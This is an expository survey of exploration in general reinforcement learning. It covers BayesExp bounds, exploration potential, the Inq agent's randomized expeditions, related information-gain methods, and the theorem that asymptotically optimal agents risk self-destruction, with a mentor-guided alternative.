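- δ, the probability that the guarantee fails
- d, the length of a burst, chosen so that the rewards beyond it are worth at most ε/12

The logarithm is natural. Values here are plain discounted sums, so they range from 0 to 1/(1 − γ) instead of from 0 to 1.

With ten environments, a discount factor of 0.9, ε = 0.5 (5% of the maximum value) and δ = 0.05, the burst length d is about 52 and the bound is about 840 million steps. This is a worst-case figure with a loose constant, which Lattimore and Hutter say could be reduced to about 200. The algorithm doesn't use the constant.

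They also prove that no algorithm could do much better in general. For every K there is a class of K environments such that any policy, in at least one of them, has a probability greater than δ of making more than

c · (log ½/log γ) · K/(ε²(1 − γ)²) · log(K/δ)

mistakes, provided that ε and δ are small enough. Here c is a positive constant that doesn't depend on K, γ or the policy, and log ½/log γ is the number of steps it takes for the discount to halve, about 6.6 for γ = 0.9. Apart from constants, the two bounds differ only by a factor of log(1/(ε(1 − γ))).

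The lower bound uses a class of environments that resembles the two levers with noise added. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other is a gamble that gives 1 or 0 with nearly equal chances. In the k-th environment, the gamble is slightly worse than the steady action until step kL, where L is a large number, and slightly better afterwards. The agent learns nothing from the steady action, so to find out whether the change has come, it has to test the gamble about (1/ε²) · log(K/δ) times in each period of L steps. In the environment that changes last, the tests in all K − 1 earlier periods are mistakes.

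BayesExp does much better if the environments are easy to tell apart. Lattimore and Hutter show this for K slot machines and an agent that maximizes only the next reward. The class has one environment for each machine, in which that machine wins with probability 1/2 and every other machine k wins with probability 1/2 − Δₖ. The number of mistakes is at most the sum of (4/Δₖ²) · log(K/δ²) over the wrong environments. With ten machines and δ = 0.05, this bound is about 119,000 if each Δₖ is 0.05 and about 1,900 if each is 0.4.

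*The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) gave an earlier algorithm that was near-optimal for all but O(K log² K) steps. It compared only two environments in each exploration phase and used only rewards to rule them out. The 2014 version removes one factor of log K from the bound and uses observations as well as rewards.

### What a computer could approximate

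Leike and Hutter argue that a theory of ideal agents is useful only if a computer can at least approach them. Their minimum requirement is limit computability, which they proved for near-optimal Shannon agents. It means that a program's guesses eventually settle on the right answer, though there may be no way to tell when they have. For example, a computer can guess that a given program never halts, run it, and change the guess if it halts. The guess changes at most once, but until it changes, it might still be wrong.

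Near-optimal policies for KL-KSA, those within any fixed ε of the best value, are also limit computable. Leike and Hutter prove only that a program could compute the exactly optimal policies of either agent in the limit if it had access to an oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program halts.

Exact optimality is harder than near-optimality because of ties. A program can approximate the value of each action more and more closely, but if two actions have equal values, the approximations may keep changing which one looks better, so the program never settles on one. A near-optimal agent can ignore such small differences.

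BayesExp combines two exactly optimal policies. The reward-seeking one is not limit computable in general, so Leike and Hutter expect that BayesExp isn't either, although they leave this open. They replace both with near-optimal policies. The resulting policy is within 2⁻ᵗ of the best expected reward when it exploits at step t, and within εₜ/2 of the best information gain when it explores. These errors shrink fast enough for Lattimore's proof to still work. If computable thresholds satisfy the condition on Hₜ/εₜ, some limit-computable policy is therefore weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, including stochastic ones.

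The theorem does not limit how long a wrong guess can last, and a real agent has to act at step t using whatever guess it has.

### Choosing the threshold in a maze

Practical versions of BayesExp also depend on the thresholds. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* describes this exploration schedule as the tradeoff for weak optimality. The agent must plan twice at each decision, once for reward and once for information.

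In the AIXIjs maze, an agent using the location model has nothing left to learn after its first reward. BayesExp would then stop exploring and stay on the dispenser, whereas KL-KSA wandered off.

Under the tile-by-tile model, revisiting a tile always yields a little more information, so a six-step plan could still be worth more than 0.1 bits even if the agent has visited each tile on the path 30 times. With a fixed threshold of 0.1 bits, BayesExp might therefore keep exploring familiar empty tiles long after it knows where the dispenser is. The short planning depth could also make the agent explore too little. If everything within six steps is familiar, the planner finds little information to gain and the agent exploits, even if an unexplored region begins on the seventh step.

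### Information that makes no difference to reward

Much of what the agent learns in the maze could never change its choice of action. *Exploration Potential* (Leike, 2016) criticizes exploring by information gain in general for this reason, because information gain ignores which facts matter for reward. Its example is three slot machines with noisy payouts that average 0.6, 0.5 and −1. Pulling any machine gives the same amount of information, so an agent that maximizes information would keep spending a constant share of its pulls on the third machine, when the number of useless pulls needs to grow only logarithmically with time.

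Leike's alternative, exploration potential, measures how wrong the agent might be about the policies that could turn out to be best. For each environment ν, let π(ν) be the policy that is optimal there. The exploration potential after history h is

EP(h) = Σ w(ν | h) · |V*(ν | h) − V(π(ν), ξ | h)|, summed over every ν in the class

This quantity is the difference between the optimal policy's true value in an environment and the agent's current estimate of that policy's value, averaged over environments according to the agent's beliefs. It lies between 0 and 1.

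A small example shows how this measure differs from information gain. One lever always gives 1/2. A second gives either always 1 or always 0, and a third either always 0.1 or always 0.2, with equal probability in each case. One pull of the second or third lever yields exactly 1 bit of information, so KL-KSA has no reason to prefer one over the other.

Exploration potential does distinguish them. With probability 1/2, the second lever gives 1 and the best policy is to pull it forever. That policy has a true value of 1 but an estimated value of 1/2. In the other worlds, the best policy is to pull the steady lever, and the agent already knows its value. The exploration potential is therefore 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 0 = 0.25. Pulling the second lever once reduces it to zero, while pulling the third leaves it at 0.25 because that lever is never the best one.

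Leike shows that an agent has explored enough once its exploration potential reaches zero. The loss from choosing the policy with the highest estimated value is at most

(error in the agent's estimate for that policy) + EP(h)/w(μ | h)

If the agent follows that policy, its estimate converges to the true value and the first term goes to zero. The second term goes to zero if the exploration potential does. Conversely, if an agent's expected gap goes to zero in every environment, its exploration potential must also go to zero, provided that each environment has one clearly best policy. Without that condition, the agent could approach the optimal value by following a different policy and never learn the optimal policy's value.

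Leike acknowledges that information about which policy is optimal is another measure with both properties. He prefers exploration potential because it is in units of reward, so an agent can compare it directly with the reward it gives up by exploring.

Leike's experiments used four slot machines that win with probabilities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4. An agent called MinEP always picks the machine it expects to reduce exploration potential the most. By that measure it explored more than the other algorithms, and it also collected a respectable amount of reward because it concentrated on the most promising machines. After 10,000 steps it had overtaken UCB1, a standard algorithm that favours machines with a high average or few trials. It didn't beat Thompson sampling or OCUCB, a refined relative of UCB1 that is given the length of the test in advance. Leike warns that MinEP generally isn't good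 at collecting reward in more complex environments. None of the algorithms he discusses here explores by information gain, so the experiments don't test his criticism directly.

The criticism doesn't affect BayesExp's theorem, because the bursts take up a vanishing share of time whether or not what the agent learns is useful. The exploration is less efficient, though, since with Leike's three machines about a third of the pulls in each burst would go to the machine that gives a reward of −1. The 2014 version would probably waste fewer pulls, because it explores only with policies that are optimal in some environment it hasn't ruled out. It would stop pulling the −1 machine once it had ruled out every environment in which that machine is the best.

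## Inq: exploring more when there is more to learn

BayesExp misses strong asymptotic optimality because it explores in bursts, and at the start of each late burst its value drops almost 1/2 below the best achievable. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduces an agent, the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner or Inq, that avoids bursts by deciding at random at every step whether to explore. The more information Inq expects to gain, the more likely it is to explore. As long as its effective horizon is bounded, Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, including stochastic ones, and it was the first policy proved to be so.

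Much simpler agents manage it in environments with a limited number of states that they keep revisiting. Cohen and colleagues were more interested in environments where the agent never returns to an earlier state. One of their examples is a chatbot's conversation with a person.

### Why the agent has to act at random

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proves that no deterministic policy can be strongly optimal. With a discount factor of 0.9, the proof starts with a world that has two actions, up and down, where up always gives a reward of 1/2 and down always gives 0. A strongly optimal policy can't choose down three times in a row infinitely often in this world, because at the start of each such run its value is at most 1/2 × 0.9³, or about 0.36, while always choosing up has value 0.5. So if the policy is deterministic, it never makes such a run after some step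 T.

A second world is identical up to step T. After that, down still gives 0 at first, but the third down in a row gives a reward of 1, and so does every later down. The agent receives the same observations and rewards as in the first world, so it acts the same way and never discovers the change. From then on, the best policy is worth 0.81 and the agent's is worth at most 0.5.

A randomized policy can avoid this, because it never has to reach a step after which such runs are impossible. But not every randomized policy works. Suppose the agent starts a run of three downs with probability 1/t at step t and always finishes it. It makes infinitely many runs, and its expected loss before each one shrinks to zero. But strong optimality also depends on the policy's value during a run. After the first down, the agent is certain to get two more zeros, so its value is 0.81 × 0.5, or about 0.41, which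 is about 0.09 below the best value. This happens infinitely often. The agent must therefore be able to give up a run at every step, and the probability that it continues must also go to zero.

Suppose instead that the agent chooses independently at each step t, picking down with probability 1/t. The probability of three downs in a row is about 1/t³. These probabilities have a finite sum, so after some step the agent never makes another run of three. A slower decline, such as 1/log t, would allow infinitely many runs of every length.

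Even then, the probability might have fallen too low by the time a rare opportunity comes up. If the agent could pull the doubtful lever only at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and did so with probability 1/t at step t, its chance of ever pulling the lever would be at most about 11%. For any declining schedule fixed in advance, there is some similarly sparse set of opportunities that the agent will probably miss. Inq avoids this problem by tying the probability to the expected information gain, which stays high as long as the agent doesn't know what the opportunity would bring.

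### Expeditions

An expedition is an m-step plan that specifies an action for everything the agent might observe along the way. For each length m, Inq finds the expedition with the highest expected information gain. It also keeps expeditions from earlier steps that would still be running, whether or not it has followed them. An m-step expedition that started k steps ago has m − k steps left.

At each step, the agent takes the next action of the m-step expedition that started k steps ago with probability

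ρ(m, k) = min{ 1/(m²(m+1)), η · V }

Here V is the expected information gain of the whole expedition, which the agent calculated when the expedition started, and η is a constant that the designer chooses. With the remaining probability, the agent takes the action that maximizes expected reward under the mixture.

The term 1/(m²(m+1)) caps each probability so that the probabilities never add up to more than 1. Each length m has m possible values of k, so the caps for that length add up to 1/(m(m+1)). The sum over all lengths is 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + 1/20 + … = 1.

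| Length of expedition | Cap for each k | Caps for all k together | Greatest chance of choosing the same expedition at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 steps | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1 in 144 |
| 3 steps | 1/36 | 1/12 | 1 in 46,656 |
| 6 steps | 1/252 | 1/42 | 1 in 2.6 × 10¹⁴ |

The numbers in the last column are so small because the agent never commits to an expedition. To finish a three-step expedition, it has to choose that expedition in three separate random draws, each with a probability of at most 1/36, though it may happen to take the same actions for other reasons. Cohen and colleagues admit that this may seem inefficient. But if the agent always finished the expeditions it started, its value would "plummet infinitely often", as it does with the runs of three downs.

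With two levers, η = 1 and information measured in bits, the agent explores at step 0 with a probability of about 64%, because there are no earlier expeditions and every new one has an expected gain above its cap. If the doubtful lever keeps failing and the agent last pulled it one step ago, the total probability of exploring is about 24% at step 100, 3% at step 10,000 and 0.3% at step one million. At step one million, Inq's value is therefore about 0.002 below the best achievable.

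Most of this exploration comes from long expeditions. At step 10,000, one more pull of the lever has a tiny expected gain, but the gain from a long series of pulls is still above the cap for a series of that length. Expeditions of 44 steps or more account for about three quarters of the total probability. The agent will practically never complete one, but they make it more likely to take the next step.

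Inq is therefore very slow when the information lies at the end of a long corridor. At each step, it chooses a given 24-step expedition with probability at most 1/14,400, so the probability of choosing it 24 times in a row is at most about 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Other expeditions that include some of the same steps help, but the odds remain negligible, as they were for the ε-greedy agent in the previous section. BayesExp would walk the whole corridor in a single burst, but Inq gives up that speed so that it never has to accept a large loss.

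### The proof, step by step

The proof starts from the fact, also used to prove the KL-KSA theorem, that the agent's weight on the true environment almost certainly doesn't fade to zero. The weight could vanish only if the history became far more probable under the mixture than under the true environment, which rarely happens in the true environment.

Exploration is limited if the prior has finite entropy. For one-step expeditions, ρ is at most η · V, so ρ² is at most η · ρ · V. The product ρ · V is the probability of taking the most informative action multiplied by its expected gain, so it can't exceed the information the agent expects to gain at that step. Those expected gains add up to at most Ent(w) over the agent's whole life, so the expected sum of ρ² under the mixture is at most η · Ent(w). The true environment has weight w(μ) in the mixture, so the expected sum in the true environment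 is at most η · Ent(w) / w(μ).

An m-step expedition yields its information only if the agent completes it, which happens with probability at least ρᵐ. The bound then covers the power m + 1 of ρ, and the overlap between expeditions that start at different steps adds a factor of m:

E[ sum of ρ(m, 0)^(m+1) over all steps ] ≤ m · η · Ent(w)/w(μ)

Suppose there are eight equally likely environments and η = 1. The entropy is 3 bits and w(μ) is 1/8, so the bound is 24m. For one-step expeditions, the squares of ρ add up to at most 24 on average. The agent therefore spends, on average, at most 96 steps with ρ at its cap of 1/2, and at most 2,400 steps with ρ at 0.1 or more. For three-step expeditions, the fourth powers add up to at most 72 on average, so the bound allows about 121 million steps at the cap of 1/36. The agent may explore less than the bound allows, but the bound doesn't guarantee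 that it stops soon.

This argument comes from Cohen's earlier work on the agent Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, which Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, names as the inspiration for Inq. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) bounds the squares of that agent's exploration probabilities, because a single random draw decides whether it explores for a whole episode.

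Since the sum over infinitely many steps is finite, ρ must go to zero for every expedition. The total probability of exploring also goes to zero, but proving this requires the caps, because there are infinitely many expeditions and their probabilities could shrink at different speeds. The caps limit the combined probability of all expeditions of 100 steps or more to 1/100. Shorter expeditions have only 4,950 combinations of m and k, and the probability of each goes to zero, so their sum does too. The same argument works for any cutoff, and a longer cutoff makes the bound on the long expeditions as small as needed.

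The agent's predictions must also become accurate for plans it doesn't carry out. Suppose that, at infinitely many steps, the mixture was wrong by at least 0.1 about the probability of some outcome of an m-step plan. By the identity that links information gain to prediction errors, the best m-step expedition would then have an expected gain of at least 0.01 · w(μ | h) nats at each of those steps. The weight on the truth stays above zero, so the expected gain would too, and ρ would not fade, which contradicts the limit on exploration.

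What remains is to get from accurate predictions to a high value. Choose a small tolerance ε, and let m be the number of steps beyond which the discounted rewards are worth at most ε. From some step on, the mixture predicts the next m steps so well that its estimate of a policy's value is within 2ε of the truth. As with BayesExp, the agent's choice is then worse than the best by at most twice that error, or 4ε. Inq follows this choice except when it explores, which happens with a probability of at most some small number δ at each step. Altogether,

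gap ≤ 4ε + 1/(1 − δ)ᵐ − 1

With a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 0.01, m is 44. If the probability of exploring has fallen to 0.001, the gap is at most 0.04 + 0.045, or about 0.085. Both ε and δ can be arbitrarily small if the agent is old enough, so the gap goes to zero.

### Bounded horizons and uncomputable agents

The last part of the proof needs a fixed m, which is why the effective horizon must be bounded. Predictions can become accurate for every fixed number of steps ahead without becoming accurate over a growing horizon. For example, if the agent's predictions k steps ahead are wrong by k/t at step t, the error goes to zero for any fixed k. But if the horizon at step t is t steps, the error at the horizon is always 1.

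Cohen and colleagues suspect that Inq would not be strongly optimal with an unbounded horizon. They also "tenuously suspect" that no agent could be strongly optimal with an unbounded horizon in the class of all computable environments, which would make a bounded horizon necessary. Strong optimality requires the gap between the agent's value and the optimal value to go to zero with probability 1. Thompson sampling already makes the expected gap go to zero in every environment of the class without any condition on the horizon, so an impossibility proof would have to rely on the difference between convergence with probability 1 and convergence in expectation.

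The question still appears to be open. Catt repeated the suspicion in 2022 without proving or disproving it. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proves a related result for an agent called AIQI, but its main theorems assume geometric discounting, where the horizon is bounded.

AIQI is still a useful comparison because it explores by taking random actions at a constant rate. Without modelling its environment, it predicts the discounted reward that will follow each action from what followed its past actions, and usually picks the action with the highest prediction. For any ε above zero, the designer can choose its settings so that the gap eventually stays within ε. The theorem assumes that the agent's class of possible predictors contains the correct one for its own behaviour, which is hard to arrange because that behaviour depends on the predictors.

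AIQI explores at a constant rate, so it never stops exploring, even when there is nothing left to learn. If it acts randomly on 2% of its steps and there are two levers, it pulls the wrong one on 1% of all steps forever. With rewards of 1/2 and 0, it loses an average of 0.005 per step. Inq's loss goes to zero, but it has to calculate how much information each expedition would provide.

No computer can run Inq for the class of all computable environments, and no computable policy can be even weakly optimal in that class. Lattimore and Hutter show this for deterministic policies with an environment that runs the policy's program to predict the agent's next action, and gives a reward of 1 only for a different action. The agent always gets 0, although 1 was available at every step. Cohen and colleagues note that a simple modification extends the result to policies that use chance. The environment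 could, for example, reward whichever action the policy is least likely to take.

Inq would be computable for many smaller classes, such as any finite class of computable environments. Catt leaves open exactly how far from computable Inq is for the full class. He thinks it might be less computable than AIXI or BayesExp because its guarantee is stronger.

### Two sizes of maze

Cohen and colleagues tested Inq against BayesExp and Thompson sampling in two AIXIjs mazes, the 10 × 10 maze with one dispenser and a 20 × 20 version of it. They kept the discount factor and planner settings of the earlier tests, including the planning horizon of six steps, and averaged the results over 50 runs. They set η to 1 after finding that values of 1 or less worked well.

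In the smaller maze, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling did about equally well. In the larger one, Inq did about as well as BayesExp and better than Thompson sampling. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is because Thompson sampling moves at random more often in a larger maze. It does so when the dispenser in the world it has drawn is more than six steps away, because its planner then finds no reward. Inq and BayesExp always have a reason to visit tiles they haven't seen yet.

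The results provide little evidence about the theorem. Inq outperformed Thompson sampling only in the larger maze, and that advantage seems to come from the short planning horizon. It didn't beat BayesExp, which has the weaker guarantee, although the introduction to Catt's thesis says that Inq "is able to outperform other known asymptotically optimal agents". The difference between strong and weak optimality would be hard to see in any finite test.

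The planning horizon also limits expeditions to six steps. The agent completes a six-step expedition by chance at most once in 2.6 × 10¹⁴ attempts, so it won't do so in any test of reasonable length. Its exploration in these mazes therefore consisted almost entirely of taking one step of a plan and then replacing the plan. This works well in a maze, where, as Cohen and colleagues say, good exploration is just visiting new places.

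Inq also takes a lot of computation. As written, the algorithm runs the planner 21 times, once for each expedition of up to six steps that could be under way, and then once more for reward, whereas BayesExp needs two runs.

### Information gain in practical learners

A learner built on neural networks doesn't have a list of possible environments with a weight for each, so it can't calculate its information gain exactly, and practical methods approximate it. Cohen and colleagues mention an early one, VIME, which Rein Houthooft and others introduced in 2016. It explores using neural networks that represent their own uncertainty.

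*MaxInfoRL* (2024) takes an approach similar to Inq's. It replaces the random actions in standard methods such as ε-greedy with actions expected to give a lot of information about how the environment works. Since the information gain usually has no exact formula, the method uses an upper bound on it. It also adjusts the weight on information gain automatically during training, so the designer doesn't have to choose a value like η.

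Other learners mix information directly into the reward. In Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, the agent uses an adjusted reward for each action:

adjusted reward = (1 − P) · (estimated reward) + P · U

U measures how uncertain the agent is about what the action does, and P is U divided by its largest possible value. The adjusted reward is (1 − P) times the estimated reward plus P times U. If the estimated reward is 0.5 and U is 0.8 out of a maximum of 1, the adjusted reward is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.74. If U falls to 0.1, it is 0.46. An agent that knows nothing about an action ignores its reward estimate, which makes sense because that estimate is unreliable. The more common method adds a bonus to the estimate, so the unreliable estimate still affects the result.

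Ma and Lee prove bounds on the agent's regret, the total value it loses compared with the best policy, in environments with finitely many states. Over a long enough run, no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. With 10 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.9, the run must be at least 40,000 steps, ignoring constants. This guarantee is far more concrete than Inq's but covers a far smaller class of environments.

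Ma and Lee give mutual information, the expected information gain of a single step, as one option for measuring the uncertainty. They use its square root, which matters because after N tries of an action, the error in the agent's estimate of its value is typically around 1/√N, while the expected information gain from another try is around 1/N. After 10,000 tries, the two differ by a factor of 100. An agent that adds information gain to its reward with a fixed weight may therefore stop trying the best action while its estimate is still too low.

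*What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) proves that this can happen in active inference, an approach from neuroscience that scores actions by the information they provide plus how well their expected outcomes match the agent's preferences. If the weight on information doesn't grow with the number of episodes and the reward function stays the same, regret can grow in proportion to time. Even with a properly growing weight, information gain offers no advantage over counting how often the agent has tried each action, though it does help when the reward function changes. Inq avoids the problem because any positive expected information gain leaves some chance of exploring, without having to outweigh reward.

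*Curiosity is Knowledge* (2026) gives a no-regret guarantee for active inference. Like Inq's proof, it uses the fact that the total expected information gain can't exceed the entropy of the initial beliefs. It assumes that the agent weights information heavily enough that some action's weighted information gain is always at least its expected loss. The gap between the expected loss and the true loss at each step is then at most the weight times the information gained, so the sum of these gaps is at most the largest weight times the entropy. This is compatible with the negative result, because if the weight has to keep rising, the bound rises too.

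Gathering information that makes no difference to reward is also wasteful, as in Leike's example of three slot machines. In *Pragmatic Curiosity* (Li, Parashar and colleagues, 2026), the designer specifies which unknown quantity is worth learning about, and the method chooses experiments by weighing information about that quantity against the expected shortfall in results. In a simulated drug search, it found an average of 9.75 new families of active molecules, compared with 2 for a search that always took the most promising candidate. In a task where a robot had to decide where to send help during a chemical leak, it reduced the risk of a bad decision by up to 39% compared with greedy sampling. Neither baseline explores on purpose, so these results are better evidence for exploring in general than for this particular method.

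*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents built on large language models mostly don't explore by information gain. They try different things because they sample their outputs at random, or because a search program asks for several attempts, not because they expect to learn more from one action than another. By the paper's definition, an agent is curious only if it predicts how its environment will respond, improves those predictions as it goes, chooses actions that it expects to improve them, and keeps what it has learned when its context is cleared.

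A few systems come close. AutoDiscovery asks a language model how strongly it believes a hypothesis before and after an experiment on real data, and rewards the search for large changes in belief, much as KL-KSA's utility does. WorldLLM keeps a set of plain-English hypotheses about how its environment behaves and revises them as evidence comes in. It worked best when its reward was the size of its prediction errors, although this kind of reward can lead an agent to seek out noise. Rewarding it for improving its predictions worked less well, because the improvement was hard to estimate.

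## The risk of trying everything, and leaving exploration to a mentor

BayesExp and Inq never permanently stop exploring, so they don't miss a lever that starts giving reward late, which AIXI can miss. But this persistence is dangerous in a world with a cliff. Cohen and colleagues, whose paper is the source of the two levers, prove that an agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment will be destroyed or incapacitated if its world is dangerous and doesn't already give it almost the highest possible reward. They also describe an agent that has a weaker guarantee and leaves its experiments to a mentor.

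### Contexts, events and opportunities

A context is a set of finite histories, such as all those that end with the agent at the edge of a cliff. A context is decidable if a program can tell whether any history belongs to it. An event is a set of infinite histories, each of which records everything that ever happens to the agent. "The agent gets destroyed" is an event. "The agent visits the cliff only finitely often" is also an event, although no finite history is enough to determine whether it has happened.

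An event is accessible infinitely often if the agent keeps getting recognizable opportunities to bring it about. The definition requires four things:

- a decidable context that occurs infinitely often
- a computable plan
- a number of steps, k
- a probability ε above zero, such that following the plan for k steps from that context always causes the event with probability at least ε

If these don't exist, the event becomes inaccessible. If an agent passes the cliff every day and a jump is fatal nine times in ten, destruction is accessible infinitely often, with k = 1 and ε = 0.9.

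Cohen and colleagues deliberately don't define destruction. It could mean that all later rewards are 0, that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes, or even that a particular person, shown the history, would say the agent looks destroyed. Their theorem holds for every event, so it holds under any definition. It also holds for events that harm someone else, such as the agent burning down the laboratory.

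The theorem needs one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven: the agent's value must not approach 1, the value of receiving the maximum reward forever. The agent may still receive a reward of 1 infinitely often. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that gets alternating rewards of 1 and 0 never has a value above about 0.53. The lever world ν∞ satisfies the assumption, while ν₅₀₀₀ violates it for an agent that finds the paying lever and stays with it, since that agent has no reason to look for anything better. Cohen and colleagues remark that an agent could stop exploring if people decided to give it near-maximal reward forever and it could recognize this, but that would amount to freezing its policy.

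### Why an optimal agent must try everything

One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether jumping from a great enough height would let him fly. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing a huge opportunity. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to test such a possibility.

Suppose a strongly optimal agent passes the cliff every day, never jumps, and has a value of about 1/2. Consider a second world that matches the true one until the agent first jumps, then gives a reward of 1 at every step. This world is computable if the true one is, since its program only adds a short piece to the true world's program. The agent never jumps, so it has the same experiences in both worlds and acts the same way. But in the second world, jumping is worth 1 whenever the agent stands at the edge, while its own policy is worth about 1/2. This gap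 recurs every day, so the agent isn't strongly optimal in the second world, which contradicts the assumption that it is strongly optimal in every computable world.

The agent must therefore jump at least once. However many jumps it survives, the same argument applies to a world in which the next jump leads to permanent reward, so it must eventually jump again.

The argument is harder for longer plans. With a discount factor of 0.9, permanent rewards of 1 that begin after a 24-step walk are worth only about 0.08 at the start, so an agent that can get 0.5 from the steady lever could reasonably stay at home. Cohen and colleagues therefore argue one step at a time. In some world, the first step alone leads to permanent reward, so the agent must take it infinitely often. This puts the agent one step into the plan infinitely often, and in another world the second step leads to permanent reward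 from there, so it must take that step infinitely often too. The same argument applies to each later step.

The Try Everything lemma applies to any computable plan, any decidable context that occurs infinitely often, and any number of steps m. Under the No Heaven assumption, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, follow that plan for m steps from that context infinitely often.

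### Every event happens or becomes inaccessible

The main theorem follows. If destruction is accessible infinitely often, some plan causes it with probability at least ε from a context that keeps recurring. By the lemma, the agent carries out that plan infinitely often. It survives each attempt with probability at most 1 − ε. For ε = 0.01, its chance of surviving is at most 37% over 100 attempts and at most about 0.004% over 1,000. Over infinitely many attempts, the chance is zero. The same argument applies to any event, so with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

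The theorem doesn't settle which of the two will happen. Catt, a co-author, writes in his thesis that such an agent will be incapacitated, "essentially it will die". That is a little too strong, because the agent might survive and lose its opportunities for self-destruction instead. Cohen and colleagues argue that losing those opportunities would be a huge loss of capacity for an advanced agent in the real world, where even a pen gives a person the means of self-destruction, though they concede that it would be no loss for a chess program.

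Destruction can also become inaccessible in a more benign way. The definition requires a fixed ε, so an agent would also count as "incapacitated" if it kept making itself harder to destroy, until its most dangerous plan had a 1% chance of destroying it, then 0.1%, and so on towards zero. But it would have to survive its own experiments long enough to become that safe.

Weak asymptotic optimality gives a slightly weaker result, that every event either happens or stops being regularly accessible. A context occurs regularly if the share of steps at which it occurs doesn't fall to zero. An agent that stands at the cliff edge at one step in 1,000 does so regularly, but one that stands there only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on does not. If the first agent refuses to jump, the gap of 1/2 at those steps keeps its average gap at 0.0005 or more in the world where jumping is rewarded, so it isn't weakly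 optimal. If the second agent refuses, this adds nothing to its average gap in the long run.

Researchers already knew that agents designed for low regret, which is measured against the best policy from the start, fall into traps if there are any. Cohen and colleagues' theorem is more surprising because it shows that asymptotic optimality, a less demanding standard, also leads to destruction or incapacitation.

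### Whether to give up the standard

BayesExp, Inq and Thompson sampling all try everything, and according to Cohen and colleagues they do so whether or not the No Heaven assumption holds. BayesExp and Inq seem to do this because they decide whether to explore based on how much there is to learn, not on how well they are doing. An agent that already gets a reward of 1 at every step would still leave to test the cliff.

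AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, so the theorem does not apply to it, and it can stay away from the cliff forever. In a comment on Cohen's LessWrong post about the paper, *Curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*, Wei Dai asked why we shouldn't give up asymptotic optimality and use Bayes-optimal agents. One argument for this is that no other agent achieves a higher expected reward under AIXI's prior, as Genewein and colleagues note, though others do better in particular environments.

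Cohen replied that a Bayesian agent may balance learning and safety better, but that nobody can say it will balance them correctly, because how much it explores depends on its prior. He would still use a Bayesian agent, but with "parents" who guide it to situations where the trade-off between learning and safety is less severe.

Another commenter objected that the theorem concerns an agent prepared for any possible universe, including ones whose physical laws change tomorrow, while people know that this won't happen. Cohen answered that people are only pretty sure of it, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty lead to the same choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. Still, the proof does depend on which worlds the agent considers. The agent must jump because its class contains a world in which jumping leads to endless reward. An agent that considered only lever worlds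 could be optimal in all of them without ever going near a cliff, but someone would have to know in advance that the excluded worlds are false.

Rohin Shah, who summarized the paper for his Alignment Newsletter, thought that Cohen's slogan, "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it", went too far. He often tries foods that he may not like, but he is quite confident that they won't kill him. An agent with a good model of the world could explore in the same way, where it is uncertain about the reward but confident that nothing irreversible will happen. Some earlier methods for safe exploration work like this, for example by taking only actions that the agent can probably undo. Shah's point seems right for an agent that already has such a model, but it is unclear how an agent could learn one without dangerous experiments. Shah agreed that an agent that must never violate a safety constraint needs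 a mentor who already satisfies it.

### Does KL-KSA's caution protect it?

Cohen and colleagues don't discuss KL-KSA, and their proof doesn't apply to it. The proof relies on a world where jumping brings endless reward, and KL-KSA's objective doesn't include reward. KL-KSA also has a reason to avoid traps, since a trapped agent can't learn about the rest of the world.

How long this reason lasts depends on how KL-KSA can learn about the danger. If it can find out what a fall does by dropping stones or watching another machine go over the edge, jumping would teach it almost nothing more, and it has no reason to jump while it can learn more elsewhere. If it can find out only by jumping, the jump remains just as informative while everything else becomes more familiar. As with the sealed room, the agent then eventually jumps, unless it loses the opportunity first.

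*An Optimal Policy for Learning Controllable Dynamics by Exploration* (2025) supports the same view in simpler worlds, where an agent has a limited number of steps to learn how its actions move it from one state to another. Planning is essential because some states restrict the agent's control, such as absorbing states, which it can never leave. The best explorer avoids certain states at certain times, and its policy changes as the steps run out. An absorbing state hinders exploration most when many steps remain, and hardly at all at the last step.

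BayesExp provides further evidence, because it follows an information-seeking policy during its bursts. By the weak theorem, it must eventually try a dangerous plan that remains regularly accessible. If its reward-seeking part has ruled the plan out, as AIXI can, it must try the plan during a burst, because doing so maximizes information gain. However, BayesExp explores more recklessly than KL-KSA, because it ignores any information it would lose after the burst.

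KL-KSA's trap avoidance therefore gives lasting protection against dangers that the agent can learn about without encountering them, or that would give it no information. For other dangers, it mostly delays the encounter.

### Mentee

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. At each step, it either takes the action that maximizes expected reward under its mixture, as AIXI would, or lets the mentor choose. The mentor could be a person or an existing agent that people trust, and doesn't have to be good at the task.

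Mentee has to decide when to ask. It has beliefs about which environment it is in, and also about which policy the mentor follows, drawn from a class of possible mentors. It updates its beliefs about the mentor only when it sees the mentor act. The probability of deferring to the mentor is

β = Σ 1/(m²(m+1)) · min{1, (η/m) · V(m, k)}, summed over every length m and every k from 0 to m − 1

Here V(m, k) is the information that Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps under the mentor's control, and η is a constant the designer chooses. The factor 1/(m²(m+1)) comes from Inq and keeps the total from exceeding 1. Unlike Inq, which calculates how much it could learn from the most informative plan, Mentee calculates how much it would learn about the environment and the mentor from watching this particular mentor.

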